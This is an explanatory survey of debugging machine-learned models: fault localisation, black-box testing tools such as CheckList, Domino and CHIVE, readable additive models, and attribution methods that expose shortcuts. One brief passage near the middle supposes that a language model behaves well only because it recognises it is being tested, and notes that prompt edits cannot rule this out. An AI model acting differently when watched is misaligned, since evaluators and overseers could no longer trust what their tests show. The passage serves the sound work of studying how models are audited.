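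### A fault that the user can read

The idea of debugging a "machine-learned program" goes back to work on sorting email. In *Fixing the Program My Computer Learned*, Kulesza, Wong and colleagues (2009) observed that when a filter learns from one person's mail, only that person is there to fix it, and there is no source code to open. They built a mail program in which users could ask why a message had gone to a folder. The program displayed a bar for each word, and users could drag the bars to change the rule, so the bars served as both the explanation and the code.

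Their filter used naive Bayes, a learning algorithm that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. An invented example with two folders, Football and Budget, shows how it works. Leaving aside absent words, which the filter in the study also counted, the score of a message is

score = ln[ P(Football) / P(Budget) ] + Σ ln[ P(word | Football) / P(word | Budget) ]

with the sum running over the words in the message. A positive score sends it to Football and a negative one to Budget. Suppose that each folder holds 100 training messages, so that the first term is zero. A colleague runs the office football team, and her surname, which stands in her e-mail signature, occurs in 45 of the football messages and 5 of the budget messages. The surname's weight is ln(0.45/0.05) = ln 9, or about +2.2. Now she writes about money. Her message contains three budget words with a weight of −0.5 each,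 and the other words are neutral:

2.2 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = +0.7

The filter puts the message in Football, and the owner of the mailbox notices. The failure recurs every time the filter scores the message. If he shrinks the message by deleting the budget words, only the surname remains and the score rises to +2.2, but nobody can say which folder a bare surname belongs in. It is more useful to delete the surname instead, which lowers the score to −1.5 and sends the message to Budget, where it belongs.

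He can then locate the fault by looking up the surname in the table of weights, where he finds +2.2. The counts of 45 and 5 explain the fault, and he corrects it by setting the weight to zero. When he re-tests, the colleague's note "Same place on Thursday?" is misfiled in Budget. It used to score +1.9, but its own words contributed −0.3, so without the surname's weight it scores −0.3. He could have predicted this, because the edit changes the folder of exactly those messages that contain her surname and used to score between 0 and 2.2.

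Real users found it harder. Kulesza and colleagues gave eleven pairs of students 50 messages to sort into five folders and recorded their conversations. Each pair ran into an average of 29 obstacles in 40 minutes. The filter had about 16,000 words, and the most common obstacle, at 41%, was not knowing which word or message to change. The study was exploratory and did not set out to show that the approach worked.

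In *Explanatory Debugging*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010) measured whether such corrections help. They asked 74 people to correct a program that labelled passages of transcripts, and to tell it which words or phrases justified a label. All four versions of the tool showed the features that had most influenced each label. One version also showed the program's confidence and how often it used each label. With that version, users' explanations improved the program's accuracy score by 18% on average compared with correcting labels alone, though individual results ranged from −33% to +204%. The other three versions, two of which gave further details of the learned rules, brought no significant change, and many of the corrections did more harm than good. The study is modest evidence for the approach, and it suggests that people who can read a rule may still edit it badly.

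### Three places for one fault

The owner of the mailbox blamed the weight, but he could also have blamed the training code, which did not strip signatures from messages before counting words, or the data, which contained too few of the colleague's budget messages. With six more of those messages, the surname would occur in 11 of 106 budget messages, its weight would drop to about 1.47, and the misfiled message would narrowly go to Budget if the other weights stayed the same. Changing the code, the data or the weight would repair this failure.

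Groce and colleagues mainly study how to choose which outputs a user should check, but they also conclude that where a fault lies depends on how users can correct it. If users can only relabel messages, the fault has no particular location, and they correct it by supplying enough new examples. If they can adjust features, the fault is a feature with the wrong weight. If they can write rules, such as a list of trusted senders, the fault is a missing or incorrect rule.

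In a learned model, a fault is something in the training code, the data or the learned rule that causes a set of failures and whose correction would remove them. A fault can exist even if nobody is able to correct it. For example, a weight of +2.2 that makes a filter misfile mail does so whether or not anyone can edit it. The available tools don't change what caused the failures, but they do affect which cause it is useful to call the fault. Some failures are not caused by a fault. If a message contains too little information to show where it belongs, even the best possible filter will sometimes misfile it.

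Kim and colleagues provide some evidence for the relative view. They took networks with a known fault in their design or training settings and searched for other changes that worked at least as well as the known repair. They found an average of 69 alternatives for each artificial fault and 28 for each real one, but none for four of the 22 faults. Ko notes that a defect in ordinary code can usually be repaired in many ways too, but there the programmer can point to the code that is wrong.

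### Looking for faulty neurons

Suppose a deep network replaces the mail filter and makes the same mistake. The owner can still delete the surname and watch the message move to Budget. But he can't then look up the surname's entry and change it, because the network has no such entry. The surname's influence passes through many weights that also process every other word, and it varies with the rest of the message. In one of the questions that Feng and colleagues shortened, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important when they removed one other word. Deleting the surname therefore explains one output, and the owner can't infer from it which other messages the network will misfile.

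Ma, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *MODE*, tried to restore the missing step. Programmers often locate a fault by comparing the internal state of a failing run with that of a successful one, and MODE makes a similar comparison using neurons, the units that make up each layer of a network. To select a layer, it freezes the network up to a candidate layer, attaches a new output layer and trains only the new part. The new layer's weights indicate how much each neuron counts towards each answer. MODE computes these values separately for inputs the network classified correctly and inputs it got wrong, then subtracts one set from the other to find the neurons that matter mainly for the mistakes.

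Ma and colleagues retrained the network instead of editing those neurons because they thought retraining was the only possible repair, though other researchers have since altered weights directly. They used the comparison to choose training pictures that would counteract the faulty features, and added three random pictures for each one they chose. For a network that read handwritten digits and did badly on the digit 1, 500 chosen pictures and 1,500 random ones raised accuracy from 81% to 91%. Forty thousand randomly chosen artificial pictures raised it only to 87%, and retraining on all the misread 1s, the most obvious remedy, lowered it to 77%.

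Across 15 networks for digits and clothing, MODE raised average accuracy on the worst class from 75% to 93%. Using artificial pictures chosen at random raised it to only 85% and took 11 times as long. These figures somewhat overstate MODE's benefit, because Ma and colleagues checked the test set after every batch of retraining and stopped when the result was good enough. They had also trained the networks on only 30% of the available data, which left plenty of room for improvement. In a fairer comparison, both methods used 1,000 pictures from the same reserve. For a face recogniser, accuracy on the weak class rose from 65% to 84% with MODE and to 72% with random pictures.

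The selection seems to have carried useful information, but it located less than a debugger would. Ma and colleagues define a bug as lower accuracy on some class than ideal training data would give. Nobody can compute that accuracy, so they count any improvement as a repair. MODE is therefore suited to a class that already has a poor score. A shortcut that raises the score, like the chest drain, would not meet this practical test for a bug.

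### Retraining and the cases that used to work

When a programmer edits one line, the code that doesn't depend on it behaves as before, but retraining a model can change every weight. If a model fails on 100 of 1,000 test cases and its successor fails on 90, the new model may have fixed 40 cases and broken 30, and the score shows only the difference of 10. Users of the 2009 mail filter had a similar problem. When they concentrated on teaching it one folder, it began to put the rest of the mail there too.

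Groce and colleagues treat a retrained classifier as a new program and assume no relationship between its tests and those of the old one. That is a sensible default for tests the old classifier passed, which have to be rerun on the new one. The inputs the old classifier got wrong are still worth keeping, because someone has already worked out the right answers for them.

With large language models, the damage can extend to whole abilities. *Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools* (2026), a software engineering laboratory's overview of its own work, warns that retraining an entire model to fix one problem tends to harm what already worked. The laboratory's IRepair (2025) repairs only the part of the model most responsible for the error. In a test on toxic language, it reportedly removed more errors than the standard approach and disturbed the rest of the model far less. Of the recent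 tools, its aim is closest to MODE's.

### Tools that debug the training program

Most of MODE's other successors look for faults in the training program, where a fault can be traced to a line of code or a setting. An early one, DeepLocalize, monitors the values inside a network during training. According to *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024), DeepLocalize detected a fault in 34 of 40 broken programs but identified the cause in only 21.

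Kim and colleagues found a similar weakness in later tools. The best of them identified 31% of the known faults on average, or 61% when any equally good repair counted as correct. GPT-4, now an old model, had the highest average in the study at 91%. But it gave five to ten suggestions per program, which raised its chance of including the right one. The nine real faults also came from the public forum Stack Overflow, so some may have been in GPT-4's training data.

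The newest of these tools is built for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the faults the tool is meant to find. A routine in a public software library merges three layers into one for speed but leaves the originals in place. A developer who then fine-tunes the model may attach her changes to the old layers, which the model no longer uses. Training finishes without an error message, but the model behaves exactly as before.

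The debugging tool DEFault++ measures each component of a model during training and identifies the faulty one and a probable cause. Researchers developed it on 5,556 labelled training runs, planting faults to produce the faulty ones. Its F1 score for detecting faulty runs, which balances missed faults against false alarms, was between 0.83 and 0.91. In a study with 21 developers, the share of correct repairs rose from 57% without the tool to 83% with it.

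These results concern code that does not do what its author intended. A network that learns to recognise a collapsed lung by the drain used to treat it can come from a training program with no mistakes in it. Kim and colleagues excluded training-data faults from their benchmark because the tools they compared do not cover them. DEFault++ also needs measurements from the training run, which an auditor who receives only the finished model does not have.

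## How much can testing find without looking inside the model?

An auditor who receives only the finished model can still run it on any input she likes. Testers call this black-box testing because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs, not its weights. Cross-validation is an undemanding version in which the inputs are a random sample and the developer keeps only the average score, so the remedy may be a better black-box test. For example, the radiologist who found that a model did badly on collapsed lungs without a chest drain used only X-rays and the model's answers.

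The general argument behind this is that a fault matters because of the wrong outputs it causes. A fault that never causes a wrong output harms nobody, and a test will reveal any other fault if it includes an input that triggers it. Interpretability would then be an indirect way to find faults, and the auditor's main problem would be choosing inputs.

### Picking inputs that are likely to fail

Testing a good model on random inputs is a slow way to find failures. Someone who checks 25 random outputs of a classifier with a 3.5% error rate will find fewer than one failure on average. Groce and colleagues looked for better ways to choose the 25 for users with no training in testing and little patience for it. They tried picking the texts on which the classifier was least confident, those whose words least resembled the training data, and those that contained the fewest of the 20 words most useful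 for classification.

They tested these rules on newsgroup posts, news stories and office e-mail, with two kinds of classifier and 5 to 25 test cases at a time. When a classifier was 80% accurate, the best rules produced sets in which 80% of the cases failed, compared with 20% for random choice. A news sorter with a failure rate of 3.5% failed on 63% of the cases chosen for low confidence. Typical examples of each category, which a user might try first, usually exposed no more failures than random ones, because even poor classifiers get typical cases right.

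Selecting tests by low confidence doesn't help find what Groce and colleagues call "surprise failures", the wrong answers that a classifier gives with high confidence. Selecting unusual texts often did find them. In three of the six combinations of data and classifier, this rule beat random choice at every confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. It did badly on newsgroup posts classified by naive Bayes, perhaps because those groups overlap and most of the failures came from ambiguous posts.

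The researchers then gave 48 people ten minutes with each version of a testing tool and 200 messages, 30 of which the classifier had misfiled. People found an average of 6.5 mistakes without guidance, 12.2 when the tool pointed out low-confidence classifications, and about 10 with each of the other two rules. One short message asked about the Mission Aviation Fellowship, and the classifier had confidently filed it under computers instead of religion. Among people whose set included this message, 9 of 24 found the mistake with the confidence rule and 19 of 23 found it with the rule about missing words.

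This is a large gain for very little computing. However, the 63% comes from cases chosen because they were likely to fail, so it doesn't estimate the error rate in use. The rules could also miss a shortcut. A model that relies on the chest drain may not distinguish a collapsed lung without one from an ordinary healthy lung, in which case the film would be neither unusual nor uncertain to the model. Groce and colleagues tested only text classifiers of a kind that predates current neural networks, and they stress that their method finds failures, which other tools must then fix.

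### Writing down part of the requirements

Developers can write down some, but not all, of what a learned model should do. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turns this partial specification into a testing procedure called CheckList. The tester makes a table with a row for each ability the task requires, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and fills each row with up to three types of test.

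For a program that rates the sentiment of tweets about airlines, a minimum functionality test is a batch of simple sentences with obvious answers, such as "I didn't love the food", generated from a template. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing one city with another. A directional test makes a change that should move the output in only one direction, if at all. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its rating more positive. Invariance and directional tests need no correct label for the original tweet because they compare two outputs of the same model, which avoids part of the difficulty of finding an oracle.

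Ribeiro and colleagues applied the tests to three commercial services and to two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on film reviews. The table gives some of the failure rates.

| Requirement | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor" is not negative | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" is not negative | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
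| Swapping place names changes nothing | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Adding an insult does not raise the rating | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |

BERT was 91.5% accurate on the benchmark sentences that contained a negation, yet it failed 84.8% of the tests in which the negation came at the end. The benchmark sentences contained so many other clues that a model could score well without mastering negation. Another model, which answered questions about short passages, read sentences like "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and had to say who the doctor was. It wrongly named the man 89.1% of the time when the doctor was a woman, but wrongly named the woman 3.2% of the time when the doctor was a man. All of these systems date from around 2019, and the results don't show how current ones perform.

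Microsoft's sentiment team already tested its service on its own benchmarks, including one for negation, and added new examples after each bug customers reported. In a five-hour session with CheckList, the team still found many bugs it had not known about. Ribeiro and colleagues also asked 18 people, in three groups of six, to test a model for two hours. Those without help found an average of 2.2 significant bugs, those given a short list of abilities to consider found 5.5, and those who also had tools for generating examples found 6.2. The groups were small, but most of the gain seems to have come from the list, since the tools raised the number of examples per test from 5 to 198 and added less than one bug per person.

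So the testers were limited mainly by not knowing what to try. The list gave them some ideas, but the Microsoft team also thought of abilities that the researchers had missed. Passing the tests also proves little. The commercial services rated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral every time, and Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the services were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

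### Searching for weak subgroups automatically

If people don't know where to look for a model's errors, a program might search for them. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that takes labelled test cases with a model's outputs and returns groups of similar cases on which the model does badly, each described in words.

The tool first turns every input into a list of numbers, or vector, using a separate network such as CLIP, which was trained on pictures with captions and places a picture close to text that describes it. Then it sorts the cases into groups. The weight of case i in group j is proportional to

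P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · [P(yᵢ | j) · P(ŷᵢ | j)]^γ

where zᵢ is the vector, yᵢ is the correct label and ŷᵢ is the answer of the model under test. If γ is zero, only the resemblance between inputs counts. A larger γ pulls together cases with the same kind of error, so that missed birds and correctly recognised birds end up in different groups even if the pictures are alike. To name a group, Domino takes its average vector, subtracts the average for the most common class in it, and picks the phrase that best matches what remains. Without the subtraction, the best phrase for a group of missed birds might be just "bird".

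Testing how well such a tool works requires models with known weak subgroups. Eyuboglu and colleagues prepared 1,235 tests from photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings, in which the weak subgroup was rare, often mislabelled, or at odds with a shortcut. Domino found the subgroup in 36% of the tests, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In the photograph tests, it also ranked the subgroup's correct name first among thousands of phrases for 35% of the rare subgroups and 41% of those involving a shortcut.

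A result of 36% means the tool missed nearly two thirds of the subgroups that were in the data and that the model handled badly. For shortcuts in photographs, grouping cases by correct label and model output worked better than Domino's more elaborate sorting. This is plausible because a strong shortcut may cause most of the model's errors, in which case grouping the errors together already isolates the subgroup. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like theirs could give users "a false sense of security".

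One of their comparisons supports testing from outside. They repeated the search using the tested model's own activations, the numbers it computes internally, instead of CLIP's vectors. On photographs, the share of correct cases among the top ten in a group fell by nearly 15 percentage points. A model that never learned to distinguish two kinds of picture may not represent the difference in its activations, but an independent network can. The gap was much smaller for subgroups involving a shortcut, where the model's activations probably contain the feature it relies on.

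A group of pictures is useful only if a person can correctly say from it where the model fails. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with 15 people and a model that detects objects in photographs. The participants saw 40 groups produced by Domino and a similar tool, PlaneSpot, and random selections of the model's errors, and described where they thought the model failed. The researchers then collected new pictures that matched each of the 180 descriptions and measured whether the model did worse on them.

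People were right more often with the tools than with the random errors. But how many pictures in a group matched a person's description did not predict whether the description was right, and different people often drew different conclusions from the same group. One way to go wrong is to ignore base rates. Suppose 14 of 20 missed stop signs are in snow. If 70% of all the stop signs in the collection are in snow, we would expect 14 even if snow made no difference to the model.

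This weakens the evidence for newer tools that researchers judge by how sensible their groups look. The user study in *HiBug2* (2025) asked four practitioners which of two tools they preferred, which doesn't show whether they reached correct conclusions. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *CB-SLICE* that when a second network describes the failed cases, it describes what they have in common, which may not be what caused the tested model to fail. Their method works on models that first predict named concepts, such as "dark skin", and base their answers on those. An auditor can change one concept and see whether the answer changes. Most models have no layer of named concepts, and using one already means looking inside the model.

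### Data from another hospital

Any search is limited to the cases in the collection. *GH-ESD* (2025), which presents another search tool, acknowledges that statistics may not reveal a failure that the test data underrepresent. The usual answer is to test on data from elsewhere. Eyuboglu and colleagues list several models with hidden weak subgroups, including the COVID-19 detectors that DeGrave, Janizek and Lee concluded were relying on shortcuts (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2021).

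Testing at a second hospital can expose such a detector, unless the shortcut also works there. But the second hospital has different machines, patients and doctors assigning the labels, so a lower score tells the auditor only that at least one of these differences affects the model's performance. It doesn't establish that the model "selects shortcuts", which is a claim about what the model uses. To support that claim, she needs either an explanation of the model's outputs or an experiment that changes only the suspected feature.

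### Changing one thing at a time

Such experiments are easy to run on language models, because anyone can edit a prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated them in *Would This Change Your Answer?* with a pipeline called CHIVE, which needs no access to the model's weights.

The CHIVE pipeline first collects 30 answers from the model under study to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. A second language model reads the answers, flags behaviour that seems odd and sets a yes-or-no question for deciding whether an answer shows it. An investigating agent then makes 10 to 15 edits to the prompt, gathers 30 new answers after each one and compares how often the behaviour appears. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the pipeline discards explanations with weak support. Each investigation costs about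 $1.90.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain an animation script. The script's randomNum function took two parameters, max and min. It multiplied a random fraction by max, rounded down, and added min. With max set to 10 and min set to 2, the random part runs from 0 to 9, so the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b without changing the arithmetic, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 answers.

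This is evidence of a cause in a way that a weak subgroup is not. The agent chose what to change and collected fresh answers under both conditions, so the drop of 83 percentage points must come from the renaming or from chance, and chance is very unlikely to produce a drop that large. Why the renaming mattered is less clear. In further edits, "upper" and "lower" also triggered the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset", which are just as informative, suppressed it. This is evidence against the idea that any informative name distracts the model from the arithmetic. The agent concluded that names suggesting a range mislead the model.

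The same approach could partly answer the question about the chest drain. An auditor could take films on which the model correctly detects a collapsed lung and paint out the drain. If the model then changes its answer, and painting out a similar patch elsewhere has no such effect, it was relying on the drain. If the answer doesn't change, she can consider the other explanations, such as too few undrained cases in training or fainter signs of disease. The experiment can't distinguish between those two, because they concern the training data and the difficulty of the films.

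Prompt edits have the same limit. Gemma may read the range off the names without ever working it out, or it may compute the right range and then answer from the names anyway. Either process would give 26 mistakes before the renaming and 1 after. The experiment also doesn't show which training examples led Gemma to rely on the names, or how it handles other functions. More prompts could test the other functions. Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a testable claim about behaviour, which leaves out the internal computation and the training data. They also expect many of CHIVE's explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, so they treat only the measured effects of the edits as established.

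Some measured effects have no explanation that anyone can state. For example, a small change of wording may change the name of a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna. Karvonen and colleagues filter out such cases, along with edits that changed several things at once. From the same starting prompts, 1,497 claims about the effects of edits passed the filters for a small model, Qwen3-8B, and 1,076 for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. The researchers attribute the difference to more capable models showing fewer odd behaviours with a concrete cause.

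### Who decides where to look?

Every fault that matters shows in behaviour, almost by definition, since a fault is a cause of failures. But the auditor still has to find an input that triggers the failure. If the failure depends on one phrase out of 1,000 candidates, she can try them all. If it depends on three of the phrases together, there are about 166 million combinations, and at 30 answers each she would need about 5 billion answers. That is too many to collect in practice, so she needs some idea of which combinations to try first.

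Karvonen and colleagues think that possible causes of a model's behaviour are easy to come up with. They took four published cases in which researchers had used an interpretability tool to find the cause of a language model's odd behaviour, and asked two older Claude models to guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. In every case, the published cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. They expect that a leading model could nearly always guess the approximate cause of an unexpected behaviour within 10 to 100 attempts. If so, the hard part is telling right guesses from wrong ones, and prompt edits are good at that. In their comparison, three tools that read activations did not help an agent predict the effects of the edits.

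Four cases is a small sample, and in all of them somebody had already noticed the behaviour. An audit also has to find failures that nobody has noticed. CHIVE looks for these, but only among the prompts it receives, and it investigates a behaviour only if it occurs in at least 30% of the answers to a prompt, so it would miss a harmful answer that appears 5% of the time. The screening model must also flag the behaviour as odd. Teaching it what to flag took the researchers more manual work than any other part of the pipeline and involved a pool of 185 examples.

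Screening a model's outputs won't flag a shortcut that gives the right answer. If ink marks lead a model to call a mole cancerous, and the mole is cancerous, the output is correct. Once somebody suspects the ink, they can test it in minutes by removing it from the pictures and running the model again. But the suspicion has to come from somewhere else, such as a doctor who knows how surgeons mark moles, a failure at another clinic, or a method that shows which part of the picture the model relied on.

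For some suspected causes, no edit to the prompt changes only that cause. An auditor may wonder whether a language model behaved well because it recognised a test, even though its output never mentioned one. She can make the prompt look more like ordinary use, but she can't be sure that the model no longer recognises the test, and a rewrite thorough enough to remove the signs of a test will probably change the task as well. Karvonen and colleagues say that their experiments do not cover this case.

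## How do interpretability methods point to a cause?

An auditor can test a suspected shortcut without looking inside the model, but she needs a reason to suspect it. Interpretability methods, which explain a model's outputs by its inputs, its training data or its internal computation, can supply that reason. Some find only correlations, such as one between a pattern of activity in a network and the presence of a chest drain in an X-ray. Others test for a cause by changing one thing and measuring the effect on the output.

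| Method | Result | Kind of evidence | Faults it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable model | The whole learned rule | Exact about the model, correlational about the world | A wrong or dangerous term in the rule |
| Attribution | Each input feature's share of one output | Causal if the method edits inputs and reruns the model | A shortcut in the input |
| Grouped attributions | Clusters of cases with similar attributions | Correlation | A shortcut used on part of the data |
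| Influence functions | Training examples that helped or harmed one output | Estimate of what retraining would do | Wrong labels, corrupt examples |
| Probes, sparse autoencoders | Information present in activations | Correlation | An unexpected concept inside the network |
| Activation patching | Change in output after copying activations | Causal test | The part of the network that carries an effect |
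| Descriptions in words | Text about an activation | Hypothesis | An assumption that a language model never states |

### Models that people can read

The mail filter had one weight for each word, so its owner could look up the weight that misfiled his mail. A generalised additive model is nearly as easy to read but can fit curves. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, it predicts the log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]:

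log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, and each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The learning algorithm fits one curve f for each feature, and the developer can plot them all. Some versions add terms for a few pairs of features, and she can plot each term as a coloured map.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model of this kind that predicts which patients with pneumonia will die, so that a hospital could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. The data covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. On 4,352 held-out patients, the model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. The gaps are small, but making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy here.

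The model's asthma term lowered the predicted risk of death. A system that learned readable rules had found the same pattern in the mid-1990s. The pattern was real because patients with a history of asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Held-out patients from the same hospitals had received the same care, so using the pattern would improve the model's test score. But a model that used it to decide admissions would send asthmatics home without the treatment that had kept them alive.

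In the 1990s, the researchers decided not to use their more accurate neural network on patients. According to Caruana and colleagues, the researchers knew several ways to repair the asthma problem but could not tell what else the network had learned. Two decades later, the additive model gave some support to that worry. It also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as low-risk, perhaps because they too received earlier or more aggressive care. A conference abstract on the work, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that the old network had probably learned the chest-pain pattern as well. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-learning system had produced no rule about chest pain. Reading one model can therefore show an auditor what to check in another model trained on the same data, but it may not reveal every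 problem.

The plots also showed a flat curve for heart rate between 40 and 120 beats per minute. When Caruana and colleagues looked closer, they found no patient with a recorded rate in that range. Hospital staff had apparently entered every normal rate as zero, as they had for missing measurements.

A curve shows exactly what the model does with asthma, but not why asthmatics in the data survived. People who knew the hospitals had to supply that explanation. Whether the asthma term is a fault also depends on how the model is used. The slide presentation *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) calls the pneumonia model a good one for health insurers, which presumably want to predict outcomes under existing care, but says it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

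Models also become harder to read as they grow. For a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the additive model had more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues showed only the six most important terms for each of three patients.

Someone who reads curves one at a time may miss a dangerous combination of values. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, therefore search for the input on which a model f differs most from a reference model f₀ that people already consider safe, such as an established credit score:

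max D(f(x), f₀(x)) over all x in C

D measures the difference between the two outputs. The set C should contain every input the model might receive, however improbable, whereas a test set contains only collected cases. With 46 yes-or-no features, there are about 70 trillion possible inputs. But if both models are additive on the same scale, their difference is additive too. If C also includes every combination of feature values, a program can find the worst value of each feature separately and add up the results, which takes only 92 evaluations of single terms. The answer is also exact for a single decision tree, but for a forest the method may give only upper and lower bounds. Wei and colleagues leave tailored methods for neural networks to future work.

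Researchers searched for the worst case in a model that predicts whether people have high incomes. As they widened the search from the test cases to the whole input domain, the worst case settled in the range of capital losses between $1,598 and $1,759, where the model's curve has a strange dip. They suspect the dip is an artefact, because people who report capital losses usually have high incomes.

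In a mortgage example, researchers searched for applicants whom a new model rated far lower than a reference model did. The most extreme test case had an income of $77,000 and a property worth $415,000. When the search could move slightly away from the test cases, it found a larger disagreement than any in the test set. This occurred with an income of at most $28,500 and a loan at least as large as the value of a $120,000 property.

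In that case the new model may have been the better one, because the reference gave everybody in the group the same 65% chance of approval, including the weakest applicants. Wei and colleagues therefore treat a large deviation from the reference as a reason to investigate. A small deviation is reassuring only if the reference is sound, since two models can agree because they make the same mistake, such as rating asthmatics as low-risk.

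### Dividing one output among the features

Attribution methods divide a single output among the input features, and many of them work on models that nobody can read. Take the hospital whose portable X-ray machine prints a marker on the films of its sickest patients. Suppose that its model computes

log-odds of disease = 4·marker + 1·opacity − 2.5

where marker is 1 if the film carries the marker, and opacity is 1 if there is a pale patch in the lung. Each feature is present in half the films. For a film with the marker and no opacity, the log-odds are 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, which is a probability of 82%. For a film with an opacity and no marker they are −1.5, or 18%. The model follows the marker, but an auditor who has only its outputs doesn't know the formula.

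LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, approximates the model near one input. It makes many altered copies of the input, for example by greying out patches of a picture, and runs the model on each copy. Then it fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. For the X-ray model, a plain linear fit to the log-odds would recover the coefficients 4 and 1 exactly, because the model is linear. For a neural network, the fit describes the model only near that input, and the result depends on how LIME alters the input and how quickly the weights fall with distance from it.

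Shapley values answer a slightly different question, which is how far each feature moves the output from its average. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a joint payoff fairly among players in a game, and Lundberg and Lee popularised their use for learned models in 2017. The calculation starts with no features known and reveals them one at a time. Let v(S) be the average output when the features in S have this film's values and the program draws the others from films in general. With nothing known, the X-ray model's average log-odds are

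v(∅) = 4 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 − 2.5 = 0

For the film with the marker and no opacity, revealing the marker first raises the output from 0 to 4 + 0.5 − 2.5 = 2, a change of +2. Revealing that the opacity is absent then lowers the output to 1.5, a change of −0.5. In the opposite order, the absent opacity lowers the output from 0 to −0.5, and the marker raises it to 1.5. Both orders give +2 for the marker and −0.5 for the absent opacity, which add up to 1.5, the film's distance from the average.

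When features interact, the order matters, and the Shapley value is the average over all orders. For feature i among n features it is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of the other features, and the fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. A set of 20 features has more than a million subsets, so programs usually estimate the sum from a sample. Sampling is unnecessary in an additive model, because each value is the feature's own term minus that term's average. Caruana and colleagues shift every curve in their model to an average of zero, so a patient's scores on the single-feature curves are already Shapley values.

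The calculation above is the "marginal" version, which fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones. It tests how the model responds to edited inputs, so it gives causal evidence about the model, although some of the edited films may be unlike any a hospital would produce. A "conditional" version fills in what usually accompanies the known features. Suppose the marker matches the diagnosis in 95% of films and the opacity matches it in 93%, with independent errors. The same film then gets about +2.97 for the marker and −1.47 for the opacity. These values mix the model's behaviour with correlations in the data, so a feature that the model ignores can get a nonzero value.

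The attribution of +2 shows that the marker raised this output, but the auditor still has to know that the marker comes from the machine and not from the patient's lungs. She has also examined only one film. If a model uses a shortcut on a fifth of its cases, she could check the attributions for several films without seeing it.

### Sorting thousands of attributions

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) automated part of this search. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was reacting to its questioner's posture. The researchers studied image classifiers trained on a public collection of photographs, including one that recognised horses.

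They began with a heatmap for every picture, showing how much each region contributed to the output. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the output score and passes it backwards through the model. In a simple version for neural networks, a unit k with relevance Rₖ shares it among the units below it in proportion to what they sent:

Rⱼ = Σₖ [ aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ ] · Rₖ

Here aⱼ is the activation of unit j and wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to k. The total stays roughly constant from layer to layer, so the values that reach the pixels add up to about the original score. The researchers then shrank all the heatmaps to the same size, grouped similar ones with a clustering algorithm, and looked at the groups.

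Some of the horse classifier's heatmaps were bright on the horse and rider. Others were bright in a corner of the picture, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a copyright tag from the same source. The test photographs came from the same collection, so the tag had also raised the classifier's test score. So far, the evidence was a correlation between groups of heatmaps and the tag. The researchers then erased the tag from a horse picture, and the classifier no longer recognised a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled it a horse.

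Grouping reduces thousands of heatmaps to a handful that a person can inspect, and nobody has to name the shortcut beforehand. However, these heatmaps are easiest to group when the shortcut is always in the same place. A chest drain, which crosses the film at a different angle in each patient, would probably be harder to find than a tag in the corner.

In *Explainable AI Reveals Clever Hans Effects in Unsupervised Learning Models*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in models that learn from pictures without labels. Such a model has no "horse" score to divide, so they explained other outputs, such as the similarity score it gives two pictures. They found widespread shortcuts. In one chest X-ray model, writing on the films contributed to their similarity score. Developers often build many classifiers on one unsupervised model, and all of them can inherit its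 shortcut. In medical and industrial examples, such classifiers lost accuracy when the data changed in plausible ways.

### Tracing an output to training examples

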